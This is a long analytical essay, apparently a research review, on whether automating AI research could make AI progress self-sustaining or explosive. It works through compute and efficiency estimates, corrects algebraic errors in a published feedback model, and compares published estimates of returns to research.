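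Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the datasets they compared were selected from the same web scrape, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only to a limited extent. Their experiments did not cover synthetic (model-generated) data or data from human experts.

Millidge's claim is best supported for small models on simple benchmarks, and is plausible but untested for the largest models. If it holds for them too, fixed compute may limit progress less than the LSTM results suggest. Researchers can improve data without designing a new network, and AI systems could do much of the work by testing one mixture of text after another. Gains from data quality must be counted only once in the marginal gain relation, so if D is only the number of tokens, those gains belong in A.

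### Anthropic's figures for training compute

Estimates of A depend on C, which outsiders often have to guess. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the missing information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities.

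These budgets are well below the earlier trend. In early 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the compute budgets of leading models at about 10^25 operations. If they had grown fourfold a year, they would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2025.

Overestimating growth in compute leads to underestimating growth in efficiency. If the figures for C are right at the start of a three-year period and three times too high at the end, annual growth in compute is overstated by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, and annual growth in A is understated by the same factor. Correcting the error would raise an estimated growth factor of 3.5 a year to about 5.

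Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137.

A would therefore show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 if measured by loss, but a great deal if measured by the index. Zvi similarly concludes from OpenAI's published losses, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

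Kaplan's figures show capability rising while training budgets stayed modest, which is hard to reconcile with the extreme model if efficiency had already reached its limit. They do not show that progress would continue with all compute fixed, because developers also use compute for experiments. A company can keep its final training runs the same size while running many more experiments to prepare for them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

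### How fast efficiency must double

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, adds time to the power law for loss by supposing that a developer uses constant electrical power while efficiency doubles ρ times a year. Efficiency here means useful operations per unit of time and power, so both better chips and better algorithms increase it.

The compute available per year is proportional to 2^(ρt). A developer who starts with one year's worth of compute and adds up everything available over the next t years has increased the total by a factor of

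1 + (2^(ρt) − 1) / (ρ · ln 2)

Raising this factor to the power −s gives the relative-loss equation:

L(t) / L(0) = [1 + (2^(ρt) − 1) / (ρ · ln 2)]^(−s)

If efficiency never improves, the bracket becomes 1 + t. The developer gains the same amount of compute every year, and the loss barely falls. If efficiency keeps doubling, the loss eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, to 2^(−sρ) times its previous value.

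Lu uses an exponent of 0.048, close to Kaplan's value for the whole loss, and considers a 32% fall in loss, which takes about 3,000 times the initial compute. The table also gives the time needed to halve the excess loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Whole loss down 32%, s = 0.048 | Excess loss halved, s = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 years | 48 years |
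| 0.5 | 20 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 11 years | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 6.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |

The first column of times is calculated as if the whole loss were reducible. Under the corrected formula, about 92% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, so no efficiency gain could remove 32% of the loss on the same text. The second column avoids this problem. Both columns add up compute over many years as if it all went into one model, but developers often start a new model from scratch. This matters most without efficiency gains, because a new one-year run would then never beat the last one. If efficiency doubles steadily, the long-run percentage fall in loss is the same whether developers continue one model or start again.

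Efficiency has to grow 3.6-fold a year, or double about 1.9 times a year, to halve the excess loss every three years in the long run. The 2024 estimate for pretraining algorithms is one doubling every 8.4 months, or 1.4 doublings a year, which by itself would halve the excess loss about every four years. This calculation excludes Ho's tenfold figure because part of it comes from post-training, which doesn't change the loss.

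Lu takes ρ as given, so the equation has no feedback loop or singularity. The LSTM experiments suggest that ρ depends partly on growth in compute. If half of the 1.4 doublings a year came from using known methods at larger scale, that half would disappear once compute stopped growing, and halving the excess loss would take about eight years instead of four.

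## The combined relation and the sum of its exponents

Lu's equation takes the growth of efficiency as given, so it cannot show whether progress feeds on itself. To find out, one has to write every input as a function of capability and add up the effects. The marginal gain relation of Jafari and colleagues allows this:

dI/dt = k · I^q · C^α · D^β · A^γ

The derivation starts from the capability gained in one improvement cycle and obtains this continuous form by letting the cycles become arbitrarily short. Ord's objection that no cycle can be arbitrarily short applies to that step.

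### One exponent from four

Suppose that compute, data and efficiency each follow a power of capability, so that C = C₁ · I^u, D = D₁ · I^v and A = A₁ · I^ξ, where C₁, D₁ and A₁ are constants. Substituting these into the relation gives

dI/dt = (k · C₁^α · D₁^β · A₁^γ) · I^(q + αu + βv + γξ)

The bracket is a constant, so this is the power-law equation again, with a total feedback exponent of

p = q + αu + βv + γξ

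Capability reaches infinity in finite time if p stays above one. Each product in the sum is one feedback loop. If u is 0.5 and α is 0.4, a 1% rise in capability raises compute by 0.5%, which speeds up further gains by 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues' rule for feedback loops gives the same sum by multiplying the elasticities around each loop and adding the products.

Jafari and colleagues also include a term for energy, but their formula for the combined effect of the inputs does not contain it. Training compute already uses that energy, so a separate term would count it twice unless energy helped in some way other than by powering computers.

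Growth can reach infinity even if no single loop has an exponent above one. Ord points out that this often happens in models of economic growth, where technology's own exponent is at most one, but population grows along with technology and pushes the total higher. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

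The constants k, C₁, D₁ and A₁ do not appear in p. Take the earlier system with p = 1.2, which reaches infinity in ten years. If α is 0.4, doubling C₁ multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.4, or 1.32, and brings the singularity forward to 7.6 years. If p were 0.9, the same doubling would speed up progress but could not create a singularity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which feedback acts after a delay. In that model, more compute, money or research effort can speed up growth without moving the system across its threshold, so rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the system has crossed it.

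The responses u, v and ξ must be causal, and an input rising along with capability does not establish that. Suppose that only efficiency responds to capability, with γ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, so that p = 0.5. Investors quadruple compute every year for reasons unrelated to capability. With α = 0.4, capability eventually grows by a factor of 4^(0.4/(1−0.5)), or about 3, each year. An analyst who sees compute quadruple whenever capability triples might conclude that u = 1.25. Adding αu = 0.5 to the correct value of 0.5 would then give p = 1. The same mistake gives p = 1 for any steady exponential growth, however weak the real feedback. It also affects estimates of p made directly from capability over time, as Jafari and colleagues propose to do with a rolling window of data.

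### When the threshold is α + γ

Jafari and colleagues state in their abstract that the relation implies singular regimes only when α + γ exceeds one. They never derive this condition in the body of the paper, where they instead test whether p exceeds one.

For p to equal α + γ whatever the exponents are, q and v must be zero and u and ξ must be one. Under these conditions, capability has no direct effect on further gains, compute and efficiency rise in proportion to capability, and data do not respond to it. If compute and efficiency respond less than proportionally, p is lower than α + γ. A singularity then still requires α + γ to exceed one, but α + γ can exceed one without producing a singularity.

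The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with α = 0.4, β = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and q = 0. Inputs that respond to capability are proportional to it. All four systems start at a capability of 1 and initially gain 0.5 a year.

| Inputs that respond | Condition for a singularity | p | Capability in year 5 | Capability in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Efficiency only | γ > 1 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 12 |
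| Compute and efficiency | α + γ > 1 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 58 |
| Compute, data and efficiency | α + β + γ > 1 | 1.2 | 32 | Infinite |

When nothing responds, capability rises by the same amount every year, whatever the exponents.

The last row contradicts the abstract. Capability reaches infinity even though α + γ is only 0.9, because data add 0.3 to the exponent. A stronger response of compute could also cause a blow-up without any contribution from data. If u is 1.3, then p is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.02, and capability blows up after 100 years. A direct effect of q = 0.2 would raise p in the third row to 1.1 and cause a blow-up in 20 years.

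The sum of the exponents can also exceed 1 without producing a singularity. With α = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, the sum is 1.3. But if compute and efficiency rise only with the square root of capability, and nothing else responds to capability, p is 0.65, which is below 1, so there is no singularity.

Jafari and colleagues derive the general condition for fixed compute and data, q + γξ > 1. If γ = 0.5 and q = 0, efficiency would have to rise faster than the square of capability to meet this condition. Here γ must describe the effect of better algorithms at fixed compute, so a value estimated while compute was growing may be too high.

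Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that efficiency and compute matter only through their product, effective compute. Under this assumption, the exponents α and γ in the marginal gain relation would have to be equal, so α + γ > 1 would mean that each exceeds one half.

Even the assumptions behind the abstract's condition depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose they hold for I, but a second analyst measures capability as J = I². Compute and efficiency then rise with the square root of J, so u and ξ are both 0.5. By the chain rule, dJ/dt = 2I · dI/dt, so q is also 0.5. This makes p equal to 0.5 + 0.5(α + γ), which exceeds one exactly when α + γ does. The threshold is therefore the same on both scales, but an analyst using J has to include q to find it.

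### Loss exponents in the wrong equation

Jafari and colleagues cite Hoffmann and colleagues for the condition on α + γ. Hoffmann and colleagues also use α and β, but for the loss exponents m = 0.34 and n = 0.28. Their formula has no term for algorithmic efficiency, so it can't be used to find γ.

A scaling law gives the level of capability and the marginal gain relation gives how fast it rises, so their predictions differ even when all inputs stay the same. The scaling law predicts the same performance every year, while the marginal gain relation with q = 0 predicts that capability rises by a fixed amount each year.

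A single training run that never ends shows how to convert one kind of exponent into the other. Let C be the number of operations per year, which is how Jafari and colleagues define compute when they turn to measurement. Define capability as one divided by the excess loss, and suppose that it depends only on the total operations since the run began:

I = (total operations)^s

Differentiating with respect to time gives

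dI/dt = s · (total operations)^(s−1) · C

Since the total is I^(1/s), this becomes

dI/dt = s · I^(1−1/s) · C

The exponent of compute is α = 1 for any s, so a developer who doubles their chips moves along the same loss curve twice as fast. The diminishing returns appear in q = 1 − 1/s. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, 1/s is about 6.5, so q is about −5.5.

If the computing rate then rises as I^u, the total feedback exponent is p = 1 − 6.5 + u. A singularity requires u above 6.5, so halving the excess loss must raise the computing rate by a factor of more than 90. This threshold matches the scaling law, under which halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the total compute.

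Inserting 0.34 and 0.28 for α and β gives a very different answer. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' best split, data rise roughly as compute to the power 0.55. The incorrect calculation is therefore

p = 0.34u + 0.28 × 0.55u ≈ 0.49u

This exceeds one when u is greater than 2, but the correct threshold for the same loss formula is 6.5. The calculation treats model size and data as if each could use the whole compute budget, but a training run must divide the budget between them.

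Inserting the compute exponent s = 0.15 instead gives p = 0.15u. The threshold happens to be correct, since p still exceeds one only when u exceeds 6.5, but the growth path is wrong. If the computing rate is constant, u is zero and the incorrect calculation gives p = 0, which means linear growth. The correct value is p = −5.5, which means that capability rises only as time to the power 0.15.

The example also conflicts with two parts of Jafari and colleagues' framework. They assume that the direct effect of capability never falls as capability rises, which excludes a negative q. They also use the observed loss exponent as an upper limit on α, the exponent of compute. In the continuing run that limit would be at most 0.15, but α is actually 1. The framework therefore excludes ordinary diminishing returns to training, and the proposed limit wrongly attributes them to α instead of q.

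### The correction for diminishing returns

Jafari and colleagues try to account for diminishing returns by multiplying α, β and γ by 1 − ρ, where ρ is an exponent of the loss curve and is unrelated to Lu's doubling rate. They combine the inputs into a single quantity called effective effort, Z = C^α · D^β · A^γ, and assume that excess loss falls roughly as Z^(−ρ), with ρ between zero and one.

In the example where all three inputs respond, the correction changes p from 1.2 to 1.2 × (1 − ρ). Any ρ above one sixth brings p below 1 and removes the singularity. At ρ = 0.18, for example, p is 0.98. The paper's derivation of the correction contains an algebraic error, which matters because the correction can determine whether there is a singularity.

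The derivation should go as follows:

1. One more unit of effort reduces the loss by an amount proportional to Z^(−ρ−1), the slope of the loss curve.
2. The rate of capability gain is this slope, times the speed at which effort grows, dZ/dt, times a factor that converts loss into capability.
3. If effort grows by a steady percentage, dZ/dt is proportional to Z.
4. Multiplying Z^(−ρ−1) by Z gives Z^(−ρ).

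Jafari and colleagues obtain Z^(1−ρ) because they drop one power of Z between the first two steps. With the correct algebra, the factor would be −ρ instead of 1 − ρ.

Capability in this derivation depends on effort alone, so Z cannot rise while I stays the same, and the two quantities cannot have separate exponents. A negative factor therefore does not show that more effort slows progress, although it may seem to.

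If capability is again one divided by the excess loss, it is proportional to Z^ρ. When effort grows by a steady percentage, capability does too, so growth is exponential and p = 1 for every positive ρ. The expression with the missing power instead gives p = 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 6.6 at ρ = 0.18 and would wrongly imply a singularity.

The third step assumes that effort grows at a steady percentage rate, which is a problem even with correct algebra. This assumption rules out the outcome being tested, because effort would grow ever faster in a runaway driven by rising inputs. It may be reasonable over a short period, but it cannot show what happens as capability approaches infinity.

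The correction also penalises better scaling. With a larger ρ, the same increase in effort removes a larger share of the excess loss, but the factor 1 − ρ is smaller. This is because the derivation starts from the absolute fall in loss, and when each step removes a large share of the excess, less remains for the next step to remove.

A separate limit on data has a similar fault. Statistical theory gives lower bounds on error: for some kinds of problem, the excess error of any method must stay above a constant times N^(−r), where N is the number of examples. Jafari and colleagues infer that the exponent of data can be at most β − r, before the factor 1 − ρ. With β = 0.3, the limit would be 0.1 for r = 0.2 and 0.25 for r = 0.05. But a small r means that error can fall only slowly, so the harder problem gets the higher limit. Jafari and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a very small r makes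 runaway growth less likely. A lower bound on error also doesn't limit how quickly error falls at any particular moment, because a method that starts far above the bound can improve quickly until it gets close.

### Errors that leave the threshold intact

The paper's general threshold of p = 1 follows from Osgood's test and holds under the conditions given earlier. The formula for p is also correct when the inputs scale as powers of capability. Jafari and colleagues extend it to exponents that vary. A singularity still follows if their sum stays above one by some fixed margin at all sufficiently high capability levels and the rest of the coefficient does not shrink toward zero. These results don't depend on the correction for diminishing returns. The other problems concern the choice of capability scale, one bound on the blow-up time and the treatment of capital.

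#### A capability scale with a ceiling

To make capability measurable, Jafari and colleagues define a preferred scale from the losses on a set of benchmarks. For each benchmark, they take the logarithm of the loss divided by its floor. They average these logarithms, reverse the sign so that better models score higher, and shift the scale to make capability zero at a chosen reference date. With a single benchmark, this gives

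I = ln(L_ref / L∞) − ln(L / L∞) = ln(L_ref / L)

where L_ref is the loss at the reference date. Since L can never fall below L∞, capability can never exceed ln(L_ref / L∞).

A text model can have very little room left to improve. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.98 and the lowest possible loss is 1.82. If capability is measured relative to Chinchilla, on a scale where one unit means dividing the loss by about 2.7, a perfect model would score ln(1.98/1.82), or about 0.08.

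Capability on this scale therefore cannot reach infinity. A system might satisfy dI/dt ≥ a · I^p for a while, but the inequality must fail before capability passes the ceiling. The scale allows at most the rarer kind of singularity in the paper's definition, where the rate of increase becomes infinite at a finite level of capability. If an analyst set the floor too high, models could go below it, but the scale would still have a ceiling unless the loss could fall to zero.

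Setting capability to zero at the reference date creates another problem, because the power-law equation gives a growth rate of zero at I = 0 for any positive p. If p is one or more, a system that starts there can stay there forever. Shifting the scale also changes the measured elasticity. In an earlier example, adding 3 to a capability measure raised an elasticity from 0.5 to 2. This conflicts with the claim by Jafari and colleagues that p is the same for any choice of benchmark weights and any increasing transformation of the losses.

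Defining capability as the reciprocal of the excess loss, L − L∞, or as minus its logarithm would remove the ceiling. Both measures become infinite when a model predicts text as well as possible. That would be what Ord calls a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure, like the infinite task length of a system that never makes a mistake. The term comes from black hole physics, where the first equations contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an effect of the coordinates.

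#### A blow-up before the start

The paper's first theorem covers systems in which the inequality dI/dt ≥ a · I^p holds only above some level I₁. For a system that starts below that level, Jafari and colleagues give the bound

T ≤ (I₁^(1−p) − I(0)^(1−p)) / (a · (p−1))

This is always negative. With p above one, the exponent 1 − p is negative, so the larger number I₁ has the smaller power. For the system with p = 1.2, a = 0.5 and I(0) = 1, setting I₁ to 32 gives

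T ≤ (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 × 0.2) = −5 years

Capability would have to reach infinity five years before the start. Reversing the sign gives five years, but that is only the time capability takes to grow from 1 to 32 in this system.

No other formula would fix the paper's bound for systems that start below I₁, because the theorem assumes nothing about growth there. Capability could stop at 10 and never reach I₁, where the inequality starts to apply. If capability does reach I₁, it becomes infinite at most I₁^(1−p) / (a · (p−1)) years later. Here that is another five years, which agrees with the ten-year total. The paper's bound is correct for systems that start at or above I₁.

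#### Exploding capital

Jafari and colleagues' formula for p originally uses the response of each input to capability, but when they add investment, they replace it with the response of each input to capital. The two are equal only if capital rises in proportion to capability. Suppose that compute and data are proportional to capital, but capital rises only with the square root of capability. With the exponents from the table, the responses to capital give p = 1.2. Compute and data respond half as strongly to capability, so the correct value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.85. The substitution therefore creates a singularity that the equations do not contain.

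A case study then lets capital reach infinity by itself. The stock of capital K follows

dK/dt = r · K^ζ − δ · K

where r is the rate of reinvestment, δ is depreciation and ζ is above one. If investment outweighs depreciation from the start, capital reaches infinity at some date T_K. Capital pays for compute, so the coefficient a(t) in the capability equation grows without limit as that date approaches:

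dI/dt ≥ a(t) · I^p

In this equation, p covers only the feedback through capability itself and through efficiency. Jafari and colleagues state that the integral of a(t) up to T_K is infinite, yet they conclude that capability stays finite if p is at most one.

These two statements contradict each other. If the coefficient has an infinite integral, capability goes to infinity even when p is one or less, as in the earlier example where the coefficient diverged in year ten. Capability must therefore reach infinity by T_K.

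The premise of an infinite integral is itself true only for some values of ζ. Close to T_K, capital grows as (T_K − t)^(−1/(ζ−1)). If compute keeps pace with capital, the coefficient grows as

a(t) ∝ (T_K − t)^(−α/(ζ−1))

The coefficient's integral is infinite only if α is at least ζ − 1. With α = 0.4 and ζ = 1.2, the coefficient grows as (T_K − t)^(−2), and capability reaches infinity whatever the value of p. With ζ = 1.5, it grows as (T_K − t)^(−0.8), which has a finite integral, so capability is still finite at T_K if p is at most one, even though capital is infinite. A higher ζ can have a weaker effect on capability because more of the growth in capital happens just before T_K, when little time remains to use it. In the paper's equations, compute accumulates from investment and lags behind capital, which makes the integral less likely to be infinite but doesn't change the outcome of either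 example.

The companion result, that capability reaches infinity by T_K whenever p exceeds one, relies on the same premise. If the integral of a(t) is finite, a blow-up by T_K is certain only if that integral is also at least as large as Osgood's integral. It could be too small if the starting capability is low or the coefficient is small.

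## Returns to AI research when AI does the research

New chips and data centres take years to build, but a developer can run a better algorithm at once on the computers it already owns. Much of the research on runaway AI progress therefore holds hardware fixed and asks whether algorithmic efficiency, A, could accelerate on its own. It usually starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

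dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−θ)

R is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. Economists usually put it below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress twice as fast. The exponent θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If θ is zero, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If θ is one, that team adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage falls as A rises.

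### When efficiency supplies the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run each system lets the developer run twice as many, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−θ+λ)

This is the same power-law equation, with efficiency in place of capability. Its exponent exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds θ, that is, when r = λ/θ exceeds one. The ratio r is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

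The case λ = 1 shows why the threshold for r is one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs 35% longer. If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much work, so the workforce finishes in 21% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

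| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Sixth | 53 months | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| All six | 14.3 years | 6 years | 3.6 years |

With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.9 years. With r at 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and it could still start out much faster than today's. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones.

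The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and θ determines how sharply, because each doubling takes 2^(θ−λ) times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and θ = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

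That forecast depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. A review of published estimates cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Reducing both exponents in proportion, to λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.36, leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 44 months.

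Whether research effort rises in proportion to A depends on the kind of efficiency. More efficient inference (running a trained model) directly increases the number of AI researchers. More efficient training gives the developer a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues get the same exponent in both cases only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Most estimates of r for AI still use training efficiency because there is more data on it.

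### The shortcut and its failures

Analysts rarely estimate λ and θ separately. If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the percentage growth of A is constant. The rise in R^λ must then exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of R equals θ times the growth rate of A. This gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Both are logarithmic rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.

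The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used roughly this method in a 2020 study of American industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. As Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), they found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up the pace therefore took about 18 times as much research effort, or growth of 6.7% a year. Chip capacity grew at about 35% a year on the same logarithmic measure, so r was about 5.

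The shortcut fails when growth has not been steady. If research effort stays constant, efficiency still improves, and the formula divides by zero. A sudden surge in effort makes the estimate too low. Suppose λ and θ are both one, so the true r is one, and efficiency is growing at 20% a year when research effort starts to triple annually. Two years later, effort has risen ninefold but efficiency only 2.5-fold, and the shortcut gives an r of 0.41. Erdil and colleagues show that the method works well if effort rises throughout and λ is large, because recent effort then outweighs all earlier effort, but that it can mislead if λ is small. AI companies' staffs have grown very rapidly only since late 2022, so steady growth is a doubtful assumption for them.

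Research effort is also hard to define. For a chess program, one could count the people working on leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow group often grows much faster when a field is new, which lowers the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues dropped many cases because they lacked a suitable measure of research effort. For example, they had a long series for the price of light, but the price decline depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble a matching series for that research.

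Output can be just as hard to measure. One set of official figures implies that the productivity of China's economy grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another reconstruction of Chinese output implies growth close to zero. Using the second estimate instead of the first would reduce r from a substantial number to almost zero.

More data and better statistics only partly help. Erdil and colleagues fit versions of Jones's equation that allow for random variation and sudden jumps, but they report that often no measure of research effort improves the fit significantly over a model with λ = 0. In those cases the data are not enough to show that more research speeds up progress, although nobody doubts that it does.

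### Published estimates of r

Chess engines offer unusually clean data, because anyone can measure how much computing time a new version needs to match an old one. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source engine, from 2013 to 2024, a period that includes a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. The study's central estimate of r is 0.83, so Stockfish's progress would not have run away even if the engine had been able to program itself.

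Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, with r between 1 and 4. Their efficiency measures may understate progress because they leave out improvements that are hard to express as compute savings, such as the changes that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

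Ho and Whitfill's 2025 paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2 in 2025, based on computer vision.

Tadepalli starts from inference efficiency, supplemented by estimates for training, and estimates that it grows 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. All the 90% and 95% ranges in the table are wide, and only the range for language models excludes an r of 1.

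| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

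The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. All the estimates for AI come from years when compute was growing quickly, so gains that depend on scale may have inflated r. But most estimates ignore gains from post-training and from better software around a finished model, which would raise r. The estimates also depend on the choice of input. Tadepalli's r would have been 0.84 if he had used a threefold annual rise in research effort, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and compute together.

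Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. That seems right, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together over the few years studied, so fitting more curves to those years can't separate their effects.

An r above one may also not be enough. Jones's equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli points out that this, taken literally, means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two returns. Efficiency increases the amount of work AI systems do on research tasks they can already perform, while capability increases the share of tasks they can perform. A self-sustaining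 acceleration requires both returns to exceed one.

The return for capability is much harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers this return from time horizons. In METR's set of tasks, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations, and the return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not a probability that runaway progress will occur.

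### The September 2026 calibration

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, a 1% gain in efficiency may raise research effort by much less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by the elasticities of the two links that run through capability. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

r × (elasticity of R with respect to capability) × (elasticity of capability with respect to A) > 1

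If the last two factors multiply to one, this reduces to r > 1.

The value of r is estimated at about one, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Research effort combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. Each input should be weighted by its share of spending, but companies don't publish those shares. Staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, so the weighting has little effect on the result.

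The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, A, is about 6.5, so doubling A adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

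Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response with a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold.

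The 9% is probably too high for its period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs compute, so faster engineers raise research effort less than proportionally. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, which is close to one estimate of its share of model training costs, making workers four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

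The threshold is no firmer than the 9%, because it depends directly on r:

| r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 1.89 | 8% |

With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the same 9% would be just enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The conclusion that it is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends more on the discounts for exaggeration in surveys and for compute than on 9% being less than 15%.

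Another approach compares improving a model with running more copies of it. Older estimates suggest that a gain of one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models gives the effect on total research effort. If the figure is 30%, the share would have to exceed half to reach the threshold. If it is 15%, even spending the whole budget on running AI models would fall slightly short. No company has published its share.

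Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise, because AI systems have only recently become useful for research. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

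The 9% is an average over the whole period, and the response may have increased recently. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent response would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Repeating the survey with each new model would show whether the response has increased.

Some evidence also suggests that the response could weaken as companies spend more on AI researchers. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour held up much better, with each 1% of extra speed costing roughly $2,500. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may get further before they stall.

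### Falling research productivity

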